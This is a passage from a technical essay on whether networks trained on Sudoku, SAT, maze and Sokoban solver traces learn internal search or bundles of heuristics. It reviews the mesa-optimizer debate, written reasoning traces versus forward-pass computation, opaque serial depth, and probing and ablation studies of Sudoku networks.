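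Vendrov said the post had moved him substantially towards expecting networks to contain something like A*, despite the extra computation it needs, and he added this as a caveat to his own post. His doubts about recursion did not extend to recurrent networks. One of the clearest known cases of learned planning involves a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present this network as a "mesa-optimizer model organism" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

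On compression he didn't move. He rejected Wentworth's argument about free parameters and thought networks generalize for a different reason, which is that developers usually train them with weight decay. This is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss:

L + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

where the wᵢ are the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. Say ten inputs all carry the same signal, and the network needs to pass it on at full strength. It can use one weight of 1, for a penalty of 1 (times λ), or ten weights of 0.1, for a penalty of 0.1. Weight decay favours the second option, even though the first needs fewer connections.

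Vendrov also argued that if most parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. He informally estimated at the time that performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that having half the parameters free would already make a policy much easier to find. He added that the freedom might lie in combinations of parameters, leaving no single parameter to delete. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov said this would change his mind if it held up.

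A later result gives Wentworth some support. Fink (2026) proved in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* that adding layers to a certain kind of layered machine pushes its outputs towards simple ones, until at great depth only the constants "true" and "false" remain. But a bias towards simple outputs doesn't settle whether a network searches. Bogosort and the sorting network produce the same output from every list of eight numbers, so this bias doesn't favour either. The compression argument needs a bias towards short programs, including ones that take many steps to run.

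One reader of Vendrov's post objected that people can invent steam engines without generations of trial and error, and that no bundle of heuristics could do this. Vendrov credited culture more than individual search. He also cited AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level and, he thought, doesn't weigh up many possible actions. The two turned out to mean different things by search. The reader considered AlphaZero's policy network, which suggests chess moves in a single pass, a clear case of search even without the surrounding tree search. Vendrov expected that the network wasn't searching, though he was less sure about it than about AlphaStar.

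### Heuristics shaped by search

*Clarifying mesa optimization*, an essay from the winter 2022 cohort of a research training programme, compares such a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. That is too little time for much tree search, so the grandmaster relies on rules of thumb, many of them learned over years of working through positions move by move. The chosen move approximates what a search would find, even though the player hasn't run one. With a little more time, the player might look a few moves ahead and skip the branches that experience has already ruled out.

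According to the essay, trained networks probably work in a similar way, using a "complicated stack of heuristics" that borrows parts of several search methods. A network that used its n layers for n steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that used heuristics. But later layers can use the results of earlier ones, so an early layer could propose a few actions and a later one could compare them. The essay cites AlphaGo Zero, which still had a rating of 3,055, a strong professional level, without its tree search. That performance could come from either good heuristics or simulated moves.

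*Searching for Searching for Search*, mostly written in 2022, treats heuristics and search as two ends of a spectrum. Even a thermostat could count as searching over two options, "up" and "down". A forward pass can't fit a search of unlimited length, so a network can only approximate one with heuristics for its parts, such as generating options, scoring them and eliminating bad ones. The approximation improves as training adds more of these heuristics. The essay therefore proposes looking for the parts instead of a complete search routine.

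Crossing out candidates in Sudoku could be misleading as evidence of search, because constraint propagation also does this and involves no guessing. Better evidence would be a network that represents two digits for the same cell, works out what follows from each, and uses the results to choose between them.

The intermediate view is plausible but harder to refute than either extreme, because almost any mixture of mechanisms fits it. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post, goes further and suggests that a network's search or planning may itself consist of simple learned rules. On this view, networks generalize by combining these rules in ways that never occurred in training.

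There is direct evidence for heuristics in large language models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, located the parts of such models that do basic arithmetic and found a sparse set of important neurons. Each responds to a particular pattern in the numbers and promotes the matching answers. They hypothesize that combinations of these neurons produce the models' answers. For example, if one neuron promoted answers between 80 and 90 and another promoted answers ending in 4, together they would pick out 84 without either one computing the sum.

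This counts against a strong version of the compression argument, since the addition method taught in school is short and works for numbers of any length. It is weaker evidence about puzzle solvers, because arithmetic is a small part of what a language model has to predict, whereas a network trained on solver traces is trained only on those traces.

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, takes the opposite view. It argues that training finds simple programs built from small parts, and that messy internals don't disprove this. In its analogy, neuroscientists study the chip in an old games console by measuring and disabling single transistors. They might find one involved in the score, the graphics and the sound, and never discover that the chip runs a program.

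Ablation in a Sudoku network could likewise make parts of one general routine look like unrelated rules. But a program in this essay's sense doesn't have to involve search. A sorting network also consists of small parts that work together, and the essay notes that a network with few layers has to do step-by-step work in parallel.

### What to expect from trace-trained solvers

If these networks rely on heuristics, their mistakes should depend on how much work the trace leaves out between steps. They should make few mistakes on a long trace of easy steps, but could fail on a short one if a single step requires an unusual pattern or a long chain of deductions. Accuracy should also drop on SAT formulas with more variables than those in training, or a different ratio of clauses to variables, even where DPLL could solve them with the same routine.

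Where the network guesses is another test. A network that has only learned which cells usually have few candidates would often choose the same cell as the solver, but it should choose the wrong cell on grids with unusually arranged clues. It might also miss some contradictions and keep filling in digits after the solver would have backtracked.

If the network has learned heuristics, researchers should find many specialized parts inside it. Ablating one should impair performance on particular cells, digits or patterns and leave the rest intact. On Wentworth's view, ablating one part should cause failures everywhere. Kniazev and Fijalkow found separate neurons for naked singles in different cells, as the heuristics view predicts. But this is weak evidence, because their network has a separate token for each placement and needs some way to promote each one, however it chooses among them.

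"Clarifying mesa optimization" predicts that networks trained to solve mazes or small optimization problems, such as packing the most valuable items into a knapsack with a weight limit, will not rediscover the textbook algorithms. It also predicts that a general-purpose model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search method could handle both. One commenter partly disagreed and expected some shared problem-solving circuits, though not a full tree search.

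Training one network on both Sudoku and SAT traces could test whether it learns a general routine or separate heuristics. A naked single in Sudoku is unit propagation in a different notation, so one routine could handle both. If the heuristics view is correct, the network should learn the rule separately for each, and patching activity from a SAT run into a Sudoku run should not transfer the deduction.

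Networks trained on solutions without traces should show the limits most clearly. Their accuracy should fall as puzzles require more nested guesses, and extra layers should help only up to a point. On the intermediate view, accuracy would decline gradually, with some success just beyond the training range. If a network kept its accuracy on chains several times longer than any in its training data, that would be hard to explain by pattern rules alone, unless its layers could cover those chains with a parallel method like Ma and Sojoudi's.

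## Whether the search happens in the network or in the written trace

A network trained on solver traces runs once for every token it writes, and an ordinary program selects which tokens to keep. If the system solves a puzzle by search, that search could happen within a single forward pass, in the written trace, or in the program that samples from the network. Only search within a single forward pass is internal search, the kind the inner-optimizer argument depends on.

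In the four-clause SAT formula from the first section, a has to be false. A network could reach this answer in different ways. It might find the contradiction within its layers and write only "a is false". It might instead write that a is true, then b, then a marker for the contradiction, and then that a is false. In that case each pass works out one line, and the failed alternative exists only as text. Or the network might write out complete assignments, some with a true and some with a false, while a separate program checks them against the clauses and discards the failures.

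Researchers can test whether the program around the network or the written trace does the searching by interfering with each. If the program does it, accuracy should fall when the program has to accept the network's first output. If the trace does it, accuracy should fall when the trace is missing or wrong. If accuracy falls in neither case, the network must be finding the answer within its layers, whether by search or by learned rules.

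### Counting serial steps

The Sudoku networks described so far have eight layers, so each pass runs eight layer steps in sequence to produce one token. The next pass can use that token from its first layer, so a trace of 250 tokens allows a chain of up to 8 × 250 = 2,000 layer steps. A more typical trace of 80 tokens allows up to 640.

Written tokens matter this much because they are a transformer's only route from late layers back to early ones, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. For example, Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the neurons that detect naked singles are in the last layer of their network, so the network has to write a digit found there into the trace before it can use that digit in another deduction.

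The figure of 2,000 is an upper limit because a token carries very little information. In the traces of Giannoulis and colleagues, a move is one of 729 tokens, or less than ten bits, while the network's vector at that position has 576 numbers. Later passes have to recompute anything the last layer worked out beyond the choice of token.

A layer is also a rough unit, since a single attention step involves many smaller operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count operations with at most two inputs instead, so that adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds of pairwise additions. They call the longest such chain between two readable steps the opaque serial depth. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, they calculated upper limits from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. For the smallest model, the formula is

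4,370 + 8 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. Going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds only 40 operations, so a long input hardly deepens a single pass, while every written token adds a whole new one. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which proposes a related measure, likewise treats the depth of a standard transformer as proportional to its number of layers, provided that written tokens count as readable.

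Complexity theorists widely believe that some planning problems have no shallow circuit of reasonable size, even though an ordinary program can solve them efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a network of limited depth to have difficulty doing much planning in one pass. But such results concern problems that can grow without limit, so they don't determine whether eight layers are enough for a grid of 81 cells.

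### Filling in the easy cells first

Shah and colleagues tested how much the written steps help by training the same 42-million-parameter network on the same puzzles with the cells in different orders. They kept only puzzles that can be solved without guessing.

| Order of cells in the training text | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Row by row from the top left | 58.64% | 7.2% |
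| The solver's order | 94.23% | 87.18% |

Each version contains the same digits, so the improvement comes from the order alone. When cells are filled row by row, the first empty cell may depend on a long chain of deductions elsewhere in the grid, which the network has to complete in a few passes. In the solver's order, the cells already filled in record most of the deductions needed for the next one, so fewer serial steps remain and we would expect the network to do better.

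Depth is probably not the whole explanation, though. Shah and colleagues also had the solver name the next easy cell, so that the network only had to supply the digit. When the solver did this, the network trained on the solver's order got 99.02% of cells right, but the one trained on random order got only 54.57%. These cells were easy, so too few layers can't have been the obstacle. Shah and colleagues suggest that training on random order forces a network to attempt very hard deductions, which may keep it from learning the easy ones. A network that does poorly without useful written steps may therefore have failed to learn a method, even if its layers had room for one.

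The 99.02% figure shows that most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong cell. Shah and colleagues call this choice "search", meaning finding a cell that is easy to fill, and they credit the network with search capabilities in their paper's title. A network can check all the open cells in parallel, and a poor choice doesn't lead to a dead end that forces it to backtrack. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles need no backtracking and that progress on any cell is progress on the puzzle. This is at best a weak case of search by Vendrov's definition.

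Their best result relies on a program outside the network to compare alternatives. In beam search, the program keeps several partial solutions at once and extends each by one token in different ways. The network scores each partial solution separately, and the program keeps the few whose whole sequences have the highest probability. Keeping three raised the share of solved puzzles from 87.18% to 91.36%, and keeping five raised it to 94.21%, the figure in the paper's abstract. Keeping five thus eliminated more than half of the failures, with the largest gains on the hardest puzzles.

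Giannoulis and colleagues later reported that the same network, without beam search, solved 67.16% of the full set of three million puzzles, including those the filter had removed. About 63% of the set had passed the filter, so the network must have solved roughly a third of the puzzles that its training solver could not finish. Either search or guessing could explain this. Where the solver gave up with two digits remaining, a network that always writes something will pick one of them, and it will be right at least half the time if it has learned anything useful about which is more likely.

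### Guesses in the trace

Giannoulis and colleagues used the same architecture but trained it on traces with guesses, dead ends and backtracking. Their network solved 98.9% of 100,000 random puzzles and did equally well on the full set of three million. The program around it always took the most probable token and never compared alternatives, so the guessing and backtracking took place in the trace. After a dead end, for instance, a forward pass has to find the last open guess, identify the digits already tried there, and write a different one. It can do all of this from the text already written.

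Written search may not account for all of the improvement from 67.16% to 98.9%, because Giannoulis and colleagues also used a different encoding and loss function and trained on puzzles that Shah and colleagues had filtered out. Still, Giannoulis and colleagues' network can recover from a wrong digit, which a network trained only on error-free traces has no way to do.

Giannoulis and colleagues reported 99.1% accuracy on their SAT variant for problems with 25 variables and 15 clauses. Their example trace contains six guesses and no dead ends, so it shows no backtracking. They don't report how often the SAT network had to recover from a bad guess, which would be a better test of search than overall accuracy.

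In a measurement of how much guessing Sudoku needs, about 99.8% of random puzzles could be solved with the rules for singles and at most one well-chosen guess. Such a guess is called a backdoor, and once it is in place, singles complete the grid. If a puzzle has 50 open cells with three candidates each when the singles run out, there are 150 possible first guesses, and a solver could test each one separately without nesting one guess inside another. The training traces probably contain deeper levels of guessing mostly because the solver guessed in an unhelpful cell.

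Their second method takes advantage of this. The network applies the singles, makes one guess and applies the singles again. If that doesn't complete the grid, the program throws the attempt away and starts over, with no record of what failed. The retrying has moved from the trace to the program. If S is the set of backdoors and pᵢ is the probability of guessing backdoor i, the average number of attempts is

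1 / Σ pᵢ, summed over all i in S

If the network assigns three backdoors probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an attempt succeeds 60% of the time, so the program needs about 1.7 attempts on average. Giannoulis and colleagues trained the network to minimize the logarithm of this average. The usual loss would penalize the network for giving any of the backdoors a low probability, even though finding one is enough.

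This method solved 99.8% of puzzles, with a median of 1.5 guesses. A guesser that knew the correct digit for every cell but picked its cell at random would need a median of 2.3, because many correct digits are not backdoors. So the network can often tell which digit will unlock the rest of the puzzle before writing any of the steps that follow. It might do this by working through the consequences of several guesses, which would be internal search. Or it might have learned what backdoors tend to look like, for example that they are often in cells with few candidates and many open neighbours.

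Giannoulis and colleagues attribute the second network's better accuracy to its training data, which included only successful guesses, so the network didn't learn to imitate failed ones. That is plausible, but the second network also had two other advantages over the first. Before each guess, the program adds 81 extra tokens to the input, one for each cell, all of which can attend to one another. Training pushes each token to predict the final digit of its cell, so the network attempts the whole grid in one pass before it picks a guess. The program can also retry as often as necessary. A fair test of the training data would keep the extra tokens and the retries the same for both networks.

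Networks can solve most of these puzzles without a written trace. Giannoulis and colleagues retrained two older recurrent networks on their random puzzles. Both have Sudoku's structure built in and output the complete grid at once, and one passes messages between cells over many rounds. They solved 92.4% and 92.6% of the puzzles. Enough repeated computation inside a network can evidently replace most of the written steps, but these results don't show whether that computation is a search or just many rounds of deduction.

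### A search loop around the network

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, leave the search to the surrounding program on purpose. Their network has only 800,000 parameters and doesn't learn from solver traces. It takes in the candidates for every cell and outputs a confidence for each one, plus a signal for whether the current state contains a contradiction. The program then

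- removes every candidate whose confidence is below about 0.1,
- starts again from the original puzzle if a cell has no candidates left or the network signals a contradiction,
- and otherwise picks a random open cell, fixes its most likely digit and runs the network again.

They tested it on Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of 422,786 hard puzzles. It left 75% of them unsolved when limited to one round of search per puzzle, and 0.0025%, or about ten puzzles, when allowed up to 10,000 rounds.

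More training made the loop less important. After 1,000 training steps, the network solved 2.5% of puzzles in its first deduction step, before the program had made any guess. After 4,000 steps, it solved 10.9% this way. Over the same period, the median number of forward passes per solved puzzle fell from 1,142 to 162. Hubinger and colleagues described this trade-off in 2019, in which effort in training replaces effort in search.

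What the network learned to do in that first step is less clear. It is trained to keep a candidate only if some solution uses it. A proper Sudoku has one solution, so a network that did this perfectly would solve every puzzle in the first step, making the loop unnecessary. Training therefore rewards anything that gets closer to the full solution, including stronger deduction rules and internal search.

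Depth matters here. Each deduction step runs the same four layers 16 times, for a total of 64 layer steps, compared with eight in the other Sudoku networks. When Davis and colleagues ran the four layers only once, accuracy dropped from 99.9% to 48%, and four times as much training did not make up the difference. The program could still guess and restart as before, so an outside search can't fully compensate for a network that deduces too little at each step.

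Davis and colleagues also used a Sudoku variant made of joined hexagons, where the loop helped more on puzzles larger than those in training. After training on 1,000 puzzles, the full system solved every test puzzle of the sizes used in training, and the network alone solved 95.5% in a single call. When they trained on puzzles with six to eight hexagons and tested on puzzles with nine and ten, the full system solved 99.4%, but a single call solved only 78.9%.

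### When the written steps are about a different puzzle

A trace can look like a search without contributing to the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this by giving networks the wrong traces. They used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and traces of the A* algorithm. Each line of an A* trace records a cell that the algorithm has added to its list or finished with, the distance travelled so far, and an estimate of the distance left. The path from start to goal comes after the trace.

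They trained networks of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 such examples. They trained a second set of networks on shuffled traces, so that each maze came with the trace from an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. If the networks relied on the written search to find the path, the second set should have failed.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
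|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Mazes without loops | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Open caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Randomly placed walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Randomly placed walls | Mazes without loops | 40.8% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on shuffled traces did at least as well as those trained on unshuffled ones in nine of ten comparisons, although none of the traces they wrote was a valid search of the maze they were given. A network trained on loop-free mazes without traces found only 10.0% of the paths. Training on traces clearly helped, but not because of the search they recorded.

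Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of shuffled traces. Shuffling a few lowered accuracy, but as the share grew, accuracy recovered and eventually matched or exceeded the original level. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as thinking, also suggests that the network may just need a consistent pattern to fit. A mix of shuffled and unshuffled traces may be harder to learn from because a network can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but can't safely ignore or rely on traces that are usually right.

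The jump from 10.0% to 83.3% is still unexplained. The extra tokens can't have added useful serial steps, because a trace about another maze carries no information about this one back to the first layer. They may have provided room for more parallel computation, or the network may have learned how grids work in general by learning to predict A* traces. Either way, the network without traces had the same layers and still failed. As in the random-order Sudoku experiment, poor accuracy without written steps doesn't prove that the task needs them.

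The network trained on correct traces may well have used them, since 97.7% of its correct paths on loop-free mazes followed a fully valid trace. But correct paths had valid traces less often on harder mazes. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the share fell from 87.9% on familiar trace lengths to 51.8% on the longest. It also fell when Valmeekam and colleagues trained the networks further with rewards for correct paths. On mazes with random walls, this training raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct paths with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%.

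It is uncertain how far this applies to Sudoku. A maze trace is separate from the path that follows it, so the trace can be wrong while the answer is right. In the Sudoku traces, the digits are the answer, so shuffling them would make a correct answer impossible unless the network also wrote a finished grid at the end. The closest equivalent is the order experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which the written steps mattered a great deal.

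### Shortening the trace

Another approach is to remove part of the written search and test whether the network can still solve the puzzles. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) first trained networks on A\* traces for mazes and for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They then had a Sokoban network write 32 attempts at each training puzzle. From each set, they took the shortest attempt that ended in an optimal plan and kept it if it was shorter than the original trace. They trained the network on the attempts they kept, repeated the process twice more, and called the result Searchformer.

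| Network | Parameters | Optimal plans in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| A* traces | 45 million | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 93.7% |
| Plans only | 757 million | 92.2% |

Searchformer's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. This result is firmer than the differences in accuracy between the bottom three rows, which are within the margin of error because Lehnert and colleagues tested on only 200 puzzles. Searchformer explores fewer positions than the algorithm it first learned from, so it must be better at choosing which ones to explore. It makes that choice within the network, but it could be using a better heuristic without looking ahead.

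The last row shows that a network that writes no search can match the small networks that do if it has about 17 times as many parameters. Written search seems to let a network reach the same accuracy on these puzzles with fewer parameters, though a sufficiently large network doesn't need it. In the maze experiments, networks without traces needed much more training data, and their accuracy fell quickly as the mazes grew. Networks that wrote out the search lost much less accuracy.

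Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared search that a network writes out with search that a program runs. One network learned from traces with backtracking. Another learned only from correct solutions, and a program sampled many of its answers and checked whether any was right. With equal computation, written backtracking did better on Sudoku, while sampling did better on CountDown, a game of combining four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

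They attribute the difference to the depth of the search. CountDown takes only three operations, with 24 choices for the first, 12 for the second and 4 for the third, which makes 1,152 possible sequences. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, so a sampled solution has far more chances to go wrong, and backtracking helps.

On CountDown, the network trained on solutions usually needed fewer than ten samples for the problems it solved, so it was already ruling out most of the 1,152 sequences before it wrote anything. The network trained on backtracking made mistakes that closely tracked those of its source solver. Qin and colleagues suspected that writing out every step made it less likely to work any of them out internally, so they trained a third network on traces that left out one step of the search. This network did about as well as the one trained on solutions, and it solved every problem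 that the backtracking network solved, plus some others.

That result is fairly direct evidence that a small network can learn to do part of a written search internally, though that part is only one step deep. Once two numbers remain, there are four operations to try, and a network can check all of them in parallel. This involves comparing alternatives, but it is much simpler than running DPLL internally.

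After Qin and colleagues trained the solution-only network further with rewards for correct answers, it solved 82 of 200 new problems on its first attempt. It had found the same solutions before this training, but sometimes needed as many as 64 samples. The training also removed most of the variety in its answers, so drawing more samples no longer helped much. The network may simply have learned to put more probability on the answers that used to succeed, which would improve its first attempt without adding any internal search.

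## What has been found inside Sudoku-trained networks

Researchers have to examine a network's activations to tell whether it compares guesses internally or has learned which ones tend to work, because accuracy figures can't show this. Kniazev and Fijalkow have done this in the most detail for Sudoku. They studied the eight-layer network that solved 97.5% of held-out grids, which they had trained on the traces of 2.7 million puzzles.

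### A map of rows, columns and boxes

In these traces, a marker separates the clues from the solver's first move, so at the marker the network has read all the clues but hasn't written anything. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three sets of probes on the activations at the marker, after each layer.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | 81 | About 80% of cells correct |
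| Whether a digit is a candidate for a cell | 729 | Complete candidate sets correct in layers 4 to 6 |
| Whether a row, column or box contains a digit | 243 | All correct in the middle layers |

Earlier studies found that networks trained on Othello moves represent the board square by square. The Sudoku network seems to organize its information by row, column and box instead, and to build the candidate sets from this information.

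The geometry of the probes supports this. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Suppose the direction for "5 is a candidate here" is the sum of three parts, one each for the cell's row, column and box, and that all these parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the directions for two cells, which measures how closely they align, would then be

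(number of rows, columns and boxes the two cells share) / 3

That gives 0 for unrelated cells, 0.33 for cells that share only a row, and 0.67 for cells that share a row and a box. The measured averages in layer 6 were about 0, 0.33 and 0.65.

The map also explains why the probes for cell contents did worse. If there are 5s in row 1, column 5, in row 5, column 1, and in row 2, column 2, then the top left cell has a 5 in its row, its column and its box but doesn't contain one. The network can still retrieve a cell's contents by attending to the token that filled it.

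The directions for rows, columns and boxes stay the same from layer 4 to layer 7. They also keep separating present digits from absent ones as the grid fills up, but the probe cut-offs that Kniazev and Fijalkow set on emptier grids no longer work.

Shah and colleagues found candidate information in their own network without training probes. They gave the network the row and column of an empty cell, even if it would have chosen another cell, and looked at its scores for the nine digits. They then compared the solver's candidates for that cell with the same number of the network's highest-scoring digits. The overlap rose from 93% on grids with 35 filled cells to 99% on grids with 75.

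The 93% overlap is a strong result because the network never saw candidate sets in training, but the test was a little generous. The solver supplied the size of each set, and the average covers only puzzles that the network went on to solve. The solver had also removed some candidates with its more advanced strategies, so the overlap could mean that the network had learned most of those eliminations, or that it applied only the basic rules and ranked the remaining digits well.

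### Testing whether the network uses the map

To test whether the output depends on the map, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 300 boards and the next placement in each trace. They patched the activations so that the map showed the digit being placed as already present in the target cell's row, column and box. If the network uses the map, it should no longer place the digit in that cell.

Patching layer 4 lowered the average score for the placement from 16.8 to −7.9 and changed the network's first choice in 99.7% of cases. These scores are logarithmic, so each point lost divides a token's odds by about 2.7.

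Part of this drop may have come from disturbing the activations in general. Patching the earliest layer tested lowered the score by 14 points, even though the map doesn't form until layer 4. The paper reports no comparison with random directions. About 73% of the new first choices at layer 4 were legal moves, but so were 72% at the earliest layer. "Legal" here means only that the row, column and box don't already contain the digit.

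Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a different Sudoku network, HRM, which has 27 million parameters and runs the same layers repeatedly instead of writing a trace. Using probes on its activations, they could predict with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule. But removing the probes' directions harmed HRM's answers no more than removing random ones, so the answers didn't noticeably depend on those directions.

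The effect in Kniazev and Fijalkow's network was much larger, and they used controls when they later ablated individual parts. Their network therefore probably uses the map.

### Heads that rule out digits

Each layer of the network has eight attention heads, which independently gather information from earlier positions. Many heads in the middle layers read mainly from the tokens for one box, or for three neighbouring boxes. A head that covers a column lowers a digit's score in every cell of that column if the digit is already there, and raises it if not.

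Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated three of these heads by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles. They then measured the scores of illegal placements in the area that head covers and in another area of the same kind.

| Head | Area it covers | Change in that area | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
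| Layer 6 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Illegal placements became more likely only where the missing head had been suppressing them. The changes were small compared with typical scores of around 17, probably because several heads often cover the same area.

### One naked single, layer by layer

In this example, the cell from the first section is at row 5, column 5. Its row contains 1, 4 and 6, its column contains 2, 4 and 9, and its box contains 3, 5 and 6, which leaves 7 and 8. The network has just written an 8 elsewhere in column 5, so 7 is now the only candidate.

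By layer 4, the activations at the newest token show that column 5 contains an 8. The head for columns 4 to 6, among others, lowers the score of 8 throughout that column, and heads for the central box lower the scores of 3, 5 and 6 in that box. At the input to the last MLP, 7 should have the highest score for this cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the correct digit had the highest score at this stage in 98.8% of more than a million naked singles.

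Other cells may also have strong candidates, and the last MLP helps to decide between them. Of its 3,456 neurons, 91 respond to naked singles, each in one particular cell. Seventy-one cells have one such neuron each, and the other ten have two. When the neuron for row 5, column 5 fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount, an average of 3 points according to its output weights.

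The neuron thus selects which cell to fill after earlier layers have selected the digit. Suppose 7 scores 10 in this cell, 8 scores 4, and the best placement in some other cell also scores 10. Adding 3 points to every digit in this cell keeps 7 six points ahead of 8 and makes placing 7 here about 20 times as likely as the placement in the other cell.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 boards with two naked singles. They ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. This lowered the score of the correct placement by 11.4 points and its probability by 0.59, and slightly raised the score of the other naked single. The drop is larger than 3 points, probably because these neurons fire strongly, which multiplies the effect of their output weights.

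It is less clear how a neuron recognizes that only one candidate is left. Before the 8 went in, the row, column and box in the example held nine digits but only seven different ones, because 4 and 6 each appear twice. A neuron that just added up the entries in the map would have counted nine and fired too early. The network must correct for duplicates somehow, but Kniazev and Fijalkow don't trace how.

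### One rule or 81 special cases

Having a separate detector for each cell looks like the bundle of special cases that Vendrov's view predicts. Ablating one detector affects its own cell but not the others, as would happen if the network had learned 81 unrelated rules.

But a network that had learned one general rule would look much the same. An ordinary program can apply the rule "if a cell has one candidate left, fill it" by looping over the cells, but a forward pass has no loop. The last MLP has to choose among placements in all 81 cells at once, so it needs a copy of the rule for each cell. Removing one copy would disable the rule only in that cell.

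Other features of the detectors don't show whether the network learned a single rule or 81 separate ones either. The detectors cover every cell, but separately learned rules would too, because naked singles occur all over the grid in training. The boost varies from 0.9 to 4.5 points between neurons, but copies of a single rule would probably vary as well, because training adjusts each copy separately.

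Reusing the same weights does not guarantee that a network learns a general rule either. HRM runs the same layers repeatedly, but Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that it can fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell. They concluded that it seems to be guessing. They raised its accuracy on a set of very hard puzzles from 55.0% to 96.9% by varying its inputs and combining several versions of the network.

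The errors that Shah and colleagues describe are also ambiguous. Their network more often overlooked an easy cell when the box made it easy than when the row or column did. Its input states the row and column of each digit, but not the box, which the network has to work out as

box = 3 × ⌊(row − 1) / 3⌋ + ⌊(column − 1) / 3⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For row 5, column 5, this gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, the central box. The network may have learned separate rules for rows, columns and boxes, with the box rule the weakest. Or it may apply one rule to all three and sometimes get the box wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest adding the box number to the input, which could help to decide between these explanations if the extra errors persisted.

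A more direct test would be to remove every naked single in one cell from the training traces and see whether the network can still handle one there. The result might differ between layers, because the middle layers look more like a general procedure than the last layer does. A head that covers three columns serves 27 cells and all nine digits, so the middle layers could well rank the right digit first in that cell even if the last layer never learned to recognize a naked single there.

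Even on the more generous reading, what Kniazev and Fijalkow found is constraint propagation, not a comparison of guesses.

### Guesses, dead ends and backtracking

In these traces, search begins when the rules for singles can't fill any more cells, and the analysis stops there. Kniazev and Fijalkow's paper doesn't explain, in the main text or the appendices, how the network chooses a guess, recognizes a dead end or resumes after backtracking. It doesn't cover hidden singles either. The network must perform these steps fairly often, since many puzzles in the set can't be solved by simple scanning.

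According to an appendix, the solver guesses by picking at random among the cells with the fewest candidates and then trying that cell's digits in random order. If ten cells have two candidates each and all the others have more, the network does best by giving each of the 20 possible guesses a probability of 1/20, just as it does best by spreading its probability over the available naked singles. It therefore has to compare the number of candidates across cells, but training on these traces doesn't reward it for looking ahead to see which guess will succeed.

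Giannoulis and colleagues' one-guess method does reward foresight, because it trains the network only on guesses that lead to a solution. Their network would be a better place to look for internal search, but they didn't examine its activations.

To recognize a dead end, a network has to detect a cell with no candidates. The map contains the necessary information, since all nine digits would appear across the cell's row, column and box. But the 91 neurons respond to cells with exactly one candidate, so another part of the network must detect cells with none.

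Resuming is harder, because digits from a failed branch remain in the text. If the network guesses a 1, writes three digits that follow from it and reaches a dead end, it then has to ignore all four. With nested guesses, it also has to work out which ones are still open. Giannoulis and colleagues' traces include the number of open guesses, while Kniazev and Fijalkow's only mark where branches begin and fail. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured the map's accuracy at different numbers of empty cells, which doesn't show whether the map is still correct just after a failed branch.

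Some evidence from SAT suggests that networks can learn this part badly. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on solver traces for 50-variable formulas. A separate program did the unit propagation and wrote out the current state before each decision, so the network only had to guess or backtrack.

The right time to backtrack depends on the current state, not on how the solver got there. Phua and colleagues collected 28,420 pairs of traces that reached the same state by different routes, and the network chose the same action in only 71% of them. Some disagreements were about what to guess, where more than one answer can be reasonable, but a separate test showed that the network's decision to backtrack also depended on the history.

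Training the network with its attention to earlier decisions blocked stopped its choices from depending on how it had reached the current state. It solved 93.4% of formulas when the earlier steps were also deleted from its input, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network. The 4.8% partly reflects the unfamiliar input, but the ordinary network solved only 16.5% even with its full history. The network could therefore learn a rule based on the current state, but ordinary training on traces didn't produce one.

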